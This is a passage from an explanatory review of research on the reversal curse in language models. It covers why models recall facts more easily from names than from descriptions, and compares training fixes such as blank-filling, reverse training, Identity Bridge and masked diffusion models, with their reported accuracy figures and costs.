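Lin and colleagues suggest that models learn the preference from pretraining text in which names usually come before descriptions. To estimate how common this is, they took 16,400 random English Wikipedia articles and extracted 101,584 sentences that contained a person's name. They used Llama 3 70B to identify which were complete sentences and which had a person's name as the subject or part of it. Of the complete sentences, 76.9% did. The researchers checked 500 of the model's classifications by hand and agreed with 94.4%.

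This figure measures whether a name is the grammatical subject of a sentence, not whether it comes before the other information. For instance, one example in the instructions to Llama 3 is a sentence about a football coach named Lowe that mentions his coaching certificate before his name, then says where he worked. It still counts as a sentence with a name as its subject.

The same is true of the fine-tuning data. The paper lists eight templates for description-first facts, and in five of them the name is the subject of the main clause, as in "Despite being [description], [name] never let it define them." If being the subject were enough for models to find facts by a name, these sentences should have helped them in multiple choice. They still scored at chance, so the position of the name seems to matter more than its grammatical role.

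The count also includes sentences with no identifying information about the person, and it leaves out sentences that refer to the person only as "he" or "she". Lin and colleagues note that including pronouns would make the pattern stronger. Counting over whole documents would probably strengthen it too. A typical biography gives the name in its title and opening sentence, so nearly all the facts about the person come after the first mention of the name, which is the order that mattered in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

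However, putting the name first does not by itself ensure that a model can recall facts from it. In a companion study that Allen-Zhu and Li summarise, every biography began with the name, but models that had seen only one version of each biography correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the attributes of people in the test group. With five versions of each biography and the sentences in random order, the models correctly answered over 96%. According to the researchers, the varied texts tied the attributes more closely to the person's name. This may be because a model can predict each attribute in a fixed text from the sentences before it, but can depend only on the name when the order of the sentences changes.

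Names may therefore become keys because they usually come first and stay the same while the text around them changes. Both are properties of the training text, so a preference for names could come from order and repetition during pretraining. The order account and the name-anchored account would then describe different stages of the same process. Pretraining would teach the model to look facts up by name, and the order of the text in fine-tuning would determine whether a new fact is stored in a way that this lookup can find.

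Lin and colleagues believe there is a strong causal link between the pattern in Wikipedia and the thinking bias, but acknowledge that proving it would require access to a model's full pretraining text or training a new model. Nobody appears to have pretrained models on different proportions of name-first and description-first text and repeated the multiple-choice test. Allen-Zhu and Li came closest when they moved the names in their biographies, but they tested only whether models could produce the names without answer options.

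A direct test would pretrain several small models on the same facts, presented differently. Some models would train on documents that mostly introduce people by name, and others on documents that mostly start with a description. A third group would see a fixed description for each person but varying names, to separate the effect of word order from the effect of consistent wording. Every model would then be trained on new description-first facts and tested on them with four-option multiple-choice questions. If the models pretrained on description-first documents scored well above 25% while the others stayed at chance, that would suggest models learn the preference for names from the way people write.

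## Can training make facts retrievable from descriptions?

Researchers have tried changing the training text, the training objective (what the model has to predict) and the type of model. Several methods enable a model to answer description-to-name questions at least some of the time, such as who directed "A Journey Through Time" after it learned the fact with the director's name first. A second aim is to end the preference for starting from names, so that a model can still use a fact it learned description-first when a question lists several names. The few methods tested for this have failed.

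Open-ended questions show whether a model can name people from descriptions, but its preference for recalling facts by name is harder to measure. The best available test is multiple choice on description-first facts, where the models fine-tuned by Lin and colleagues scored at about chance. A higher score would not prove that the preference had gone, because training might instead have taught the model to recall each description from the name.

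### More training and practice questions

Neural networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, so Lin and colleagues tried training for longer. They fine-tuned on the description-first facts alone for 20 epochs instead of three. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, so it appeared about 600 times instead of 90. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near 25% throughout.

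They also tried giving the models practice. They invented another group of celebrities, described them in the same description-first form, and added multiple-choice questions about them with answers. Some runs mixed the questions in with the documents, and others used them in a later round of fine-tuning. Some answers included written recall steps. The models got better at new questions about the practice group but still guessed on questions about the original people.

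The models had practised the same kind of question on the same kind of fact, so it is less likely that they failed because the format was unfamiliar. They may have improved on the practice group because those questions gave a name and were followed by the correct description, while the documents never put the name first.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that practice questions about some people help a model answer questions about others, but every biography in their study began with the person's name. Lin and colleagues think the thinking bias explains why the same approach failed here.

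### Filling in blanks

The third attempt changed the objective. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, attribute part of the reversal curse to next-token prediction, so they fine-tuned Llama models differently:

1. They hid about 15% of the tokens in each text at random.
2. They let the model attend to the text on both sides of each gap.
3. They trained it to predict the hidden tokens.
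4. In about half of the training steps, they used ordinary next-token prediction, so that the model could still write normal text.

When "Daphne Barrington" is hidden, the model has to predict her name from the film, which comes later in the sentence. After training, the model reads from left to right again.

On facts written with the name first, this raised Llama 7B's accuracy at producing the name when given the description from 0% to 68.3%, without lowering its accuracy in the trained direction. GLM-2B, a model built for filling in blanks, scored 88% when Lv and colleagues fine-tuned it with that objective and 0% when they fine-tuned it on the same facts with next-token prediction, so the training objective made the difference.

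Lin and colleagues applied the method to their own mixture of name-first and description-first facts. The table shows percentage scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Facts | Objective | Open-ended, name → description | Open-ended, description → name | Multiple choice, name → description | Multiple choice, description → name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-first | Next token | 92.3 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Name-first | Blank-filling | 95.6 | 92.1 | 49.7 | 55.2 |
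| Description-first | Next token | 6.5 | 93.6 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| Description-first | Blank-filling | 5.3 | 100.0 | 25.5 | 24.5 |

For name-first facts, blank-filling almost eliminated the reversal curse in open-ended questions. For description-first facts, it left multiple-choice scores at chance.

After blank-filling, the model could name nearly everyone in both groups from a description. It could recall descriptions from names far more often in one group than in the other (95.6% against 5.3%), and its multiple-choice accuracy also differed between the groups. The ability to get from description to name, which the model showed in open-ended questions, therefore did not help in multiple choice. Accuracy there depended on whether the model could recall the description from the name, as name-anchored recall predicts.

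The description-first facts still lacked a link from the name, so the result doesn't show that the preference for names would persist in a model with links in both directions. It also fits the alternative suggested by Wang and Sun's work, that the model recalls the right name but can't match it to the one in the list.

Multiple-choice scores on name-first facts fell by 10 to 16 points, which fits neither explanation, since the model had gained a link and lost none. However, the researchers had changed more than the training objective. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, for up to 60 epochs, and the model could read in both directions during training but not during the test.

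Llama 2 13B gave similar results. Its multiple-choice scores on description-first facts were slightly higher, at 29.7% and 33.2%, but with only 30 people, the higher score is one standard error above guessing.

Lv and colleagues had also found that blank-filling doesn't help equally in both directions, even though it hides parts of both names and descriptions. When they trained models on description-first facts, the correct description became more probable after the name, but the models still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suggest that models treat a name as having many possible descriptions, since the same man can be a president and a car enthusiast.

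The length of a description may matter too. If training hides 15% of the tokens, a 19-token description loses about three, which the model can often guess from the neighbouring words. The model almost never has to produce a whole description from a name.

### Training on reversed text

Another approach keeps next-token prediction and changes the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. Reversing all the words would turn the Barrington sentence into "Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne". Because the film comes before the director, next-token training strengthens the link needed to answer description-to-name questions, but it also teaches the model to write her name backwards.

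To avoid this, the researchers used a program that recognises names and kept the words within each name in order. If the program recognises both names, the sentence becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". They also tried a version that doesn't need this program. They cut the text into pieces of random length and reversed the order of the pieces but not the words inside them. They made new cuts each time the model saw the text.

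In a test with invented code names, models trained on text with its word order fully reversed recalled 95.8% of two-word names but only 2.0% of five-word names. When the reversal kept each name intact, models recalled 100% of names at every length. Models given ordinary training recalled 0%.

The fictitious celebrities show that descriptions have to stay intact as well. These are the percentage scores of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the direction that the original text did not teach:

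| Fine-tuning | Name-first facts: name from description | Description-first facts: description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Plus reversed text, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Plus reversed text, random pieces of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

When reverse training keeps only names intact, it reverses the words of a description, so the model can't produce the description in normal order. A piece of up to 25 tokens can hold a whole description. In further tests with shorter pieces, the models again did poorly at producing descriptions. Reverse training with long pieces can therefore teach a model to produce a description from a name, which blank-filling did not.

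The gains were smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used the method in pretraining. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name celebrities given their parents' names. The ordinary model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts on 3.9% of questions. A model also trained on reversed text, 5% of which kept names intact, did so on 10.4%. Both scores are low because the models were small and were not fine-tuned to answer questions.

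### Why one attribute may not be enough

Reverse training can also fail when a question gives only a birth date, a limit that matters for everyday questions. Golovneva and colleagues used Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of 100,000 invented people, all of which start with the person's name. With names kept intact in the reversed text, a model gave the full name 99.0% of the time from all six attributes, 87.8% from three, and 0.0% from the birth date alone.

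In a reversed biography, the name comes after everything else. Training therefore raises

p(name | employer, field of study, university, birth city, birth date, …),

while the question asks for

p(name | birth date).

The model has learned to predict the name from the attributes together, and one of them by itself is not a close enough match. (Some of the people probably share a birth date, since 100,000 different dates would span 274 years. That would lower the score, but not to zero.)

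With names kept intact, the same models could give a person's full name almost every time but scored only 0.3% when they had to start with the surname. They evidently needed to produce the first name before they could produce the surname. With word-by-word reversal, the scores were 99.3% for surnames and 0.0% for full names, because the surname comes first in the reversed text.

Training can thus make facts retrievable from a description, but perhaps only when the description closely resembles the training text. People asking about someone usually mention one or two facts, not a complete biography in reverse.

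### Does the model store one fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can retrieve from either end, or two facts that happen to agree. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence of which of these happens in models that had overcome the reversal curse. They call the entity that comes first in the training sentence the *source*, which for the name-first celebrities is the person's name.

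One method trained BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters that reads in both directions, to fill in hidden tokens. The other trained Gemma-3 4B, which reads from left to right, to predict the complete text after seeing a copy with some tokens hidden. On held-out celebrities, BERT named the person from the description 86.4% of the time and Gemma 45.0%. The models differ in too many ways for these results to show which method is better.

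When the researchers never hid the source, so that neither model had to predict it from the rest of the sentence, accuracy in the reverse direction fell to 0%. The same happened with comparisons between invented things and with abstract symbols. The models therefore needed practice predicting the name, and reading in both directions was not enough without it.

In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to fill in the first entity and the relation but never hid the second entity. When they tested it in the ordinary direction, giving it the first entity and asking for the second exactly as in the training sentence, it scored 0%. The model had read the second entity in every example and used it to make predictions, but had never learned to produce it.

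These results suggest that each direction needs its own training. To see whether the two directions are also stored separately, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the MLP activity at the position where each model gives its answer. They compared the activity for 20 facts with the activity for their reverses, and found that the two were far apart in both models.

They also tested whether the model's activity changes in a consistent way from a fact to its reverse. They subtracted the activity for the reverse from the activity for the fact and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between other pairs of facts. In the Gemma model, the classifier could not distinguish them from differences between unrelated facts, and in BERT it mostly could not distinguish them from differences between facts with the same source.

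Training thus seems to add the second entry that the one-fact memory described earlier would need to find a name from a description. The model can then answer both questions without a single representation of the fact that works in both directions.

The activity measurements are weaker evidence for this than the training experiments are. At the answer position, the model is about to produce different entities for the forward and reverse questions, so the activity might differ even if both answers came from a shared store. A linear classifier would also miss a more complicated relationship, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

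### Adding statements that seem to say nothing

The *Identity Bridge* method does not require reversed text or a new objective. Ma and colleagues, who proved that statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" can help a one-layer model reverse facts, also tested the idea on Llama 3.2 1B. They randomly paired 100 husbands and wives and trained the model on three kinds of question for each couple:

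- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (They repeated this one six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

They then asked the model for Bob's wife, a fact the training text had never stated directly. The model was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on the husband's name alone. Facts about parents and children gave a similar result.

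The method trains the model to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as equivalent. The model learns that both have the name Bob, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. If it applies the second fact to "Bob" as well, it will answer that Bob's wife is Alice. The middle question also trains the model to produce Alice's name, which fits the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that the source has to be something the model predicts.

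The wording of the questions matters a lot. The plain form from the proof, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work at all in the real language model, although it means the same as the other wording. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating whichever name the question contained. Early in training, it nearly always answered that Bob's wife was Bob. With the plain form, it still did so about 60% of the time at the end of training.

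The model's score also depended on the length of the names. It scored nearly 100% when people's names were one-token numbers, about 50% with two-token names such as "Sophia", and 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina". A full name such as "Uriah Hawthorne" is likely to be longer than three tokens, and a description is much longer. Every fact in these experiments links one name to another, so the experiments don't show whether the method would help with descriptions.

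### Models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion models train on blank-filling from the start. Jeon and colleagues explain why this should help with reversal. In their simplified one-layer model, a visible word B adds

α · E(B → A)

to the score for putting the word A in a gap. E(B → A) is a stored number that expresses how strongly B suggests A, and α is the attention that the gap pays to B. Suppose that training hides A in the sentence "A is B". Learning to fill the gap increases E(B → A). In the reversed sentence "B is A", the gap comes after B instead of before it. This changes α, but the stored number stays the same, so the model can use it again.

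This account also has separate entries for the two directions, E(B → A) and E(A → B). Unlike a left-to-right model, a diffusion model can learn both from one sentence, because training sometimes hides A and sometimes B.

Whether the model can reuse the stored number depends on how it represents word positions. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion models on pairs of letters that always came in the same order. With the position method that most current language models use, accuracy was 99.3% in the trained order and 43.1% in reverse. Reverse accuracy was 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention according to distance, and 11.5% with one that mixes the position into each word's vector. An ordinary left-to-right model scored 0% in reverse.

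The researchers then fine-tuned the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on parent-child pairs stated in one order. Accuracy in the reverse order was between 44% and 54%, compared with at most 16% for three left-to-right models. On another collection of facts, LLaDA reached 81.5% and Dream 35.0%, while none of the left-to-right models exceeded 3%. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA.

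Diffusion models are therefore less affected by the reversal curse, but they still show it. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-8B on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". The model correctly answered 92.0% of questions that asked for A's parent, but only 46.7% of those that asked "Who is B's child?" When the question was "Whose parent is B?", accuracy fell to 24.9%.

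Unfamiliar wording may also cause some of the failures in the reverse direction. The model scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", even though this question gives the same person as the training sentence and asks for the same answer.

The results were much worse for companies and their chief executives. After training on statements that put the company first, LLaDA named the executive from the company 83.7% of the time, but the company from the executive less than 1% of the time. He et al. attribute this to unbalanced data. Another possible explanation is that the parent–child scores are too high, because those pairs include famous families, such as Johnny Depp and his daughter, and the model may have known some of them from pretraining.

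The paper's own remedy is to hide whole names instead of parts of them, add reversed statements for 200 of the facts, and train the model to state the inverse relation ("A's parent is B, therefore A is B's child"). This raised accuracy from 46.7% to 49.8% on "Who is B's child?" and to about 3% on the reversed company questions. The gain is small, given that the added statements directly supplied the reverse of 13% of the parent–child facts.

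### What the methods cost

Reverse training has the best-documented trade-offs, because Golovneva and colleagues compared it with two ordinary models. It doubles the number of training tokens from each text. On nine standard tests, the model trained on random pieces in reverse order averaged 48.8%. An ordinary model that used the same amount of computation on twice as much text averaged 49.4%, and one that saw the same text only in its normal order averaged 47.5%. Reverse training therefore lowers scores slightly when computation is limited, and raises them when text is limited.

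Blank-filling requires changes to the model's attention during training. In tests by Lv and colleagues, models trained only on blanks tended to produce rambling text and failed to end it properly, so the method also includes ordinary training steps. The method's wider benefits were modest. On maths problems that give the result and ask for one of the starting numbers, it raised accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%.

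The Identity Bridge needs extra questions for every fact, and someone has to know the inverse of each relation. Its accuracy is also sensitive to *weight decay*, a training setting that keeps weights small. Accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

The table sets these costs against the two aims.

| Method | Main cost | Can the model name people from descriptions? | Do description-first facts work in multiple choice? |
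|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Nearly seven times as many epochs | Not tested on name-first facts | No |
| Practice questions | Written questions and answers | Not tested on name-first facts | Only for people in the practice questions |
| Blank-filling | Modified attention; lower multiple-choice scores on name-first facts | Yes | No |
| Reverse training | Twice as many tokens per text | Yes, if the question gives enough of the description | Not tested |
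| Hidden-token copy before the full text | Each example contains the text twice | Sometimes | Not tested |
| Identity Bridge | Extra questions for every fact; sensitive settings | Tested only on pairs of names | Not tested |
| Masked diffusion | A different type of model | Sometimes, though most tests used pairs of names | Not tested |

Reverse training with random pieces is the most promising candidate for the missing multiple-choice test, because models trained this way could recall 70% of descriptions from the name, even for facts written with the description first. If their multiple-choice scores rose well above the 25% expected by chance, the earlier failures were probably due to a missing link from the name to the description. The models might still tend to start from names, but this would do less harm. If the scores stayed at chance, the missing link could not be the whole explanation.

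Lin and colleagues instead suggest rewriting all training documents so that names come first. This should make more facts usable in multiple-choice questions, but it would leave the preference for names in place and wouldn't fix the reversal curse in open-ended questions. Writing each fact in both orders would avoid that problem, although someone would have to find the facts and decide which descriptions people are likely to use.
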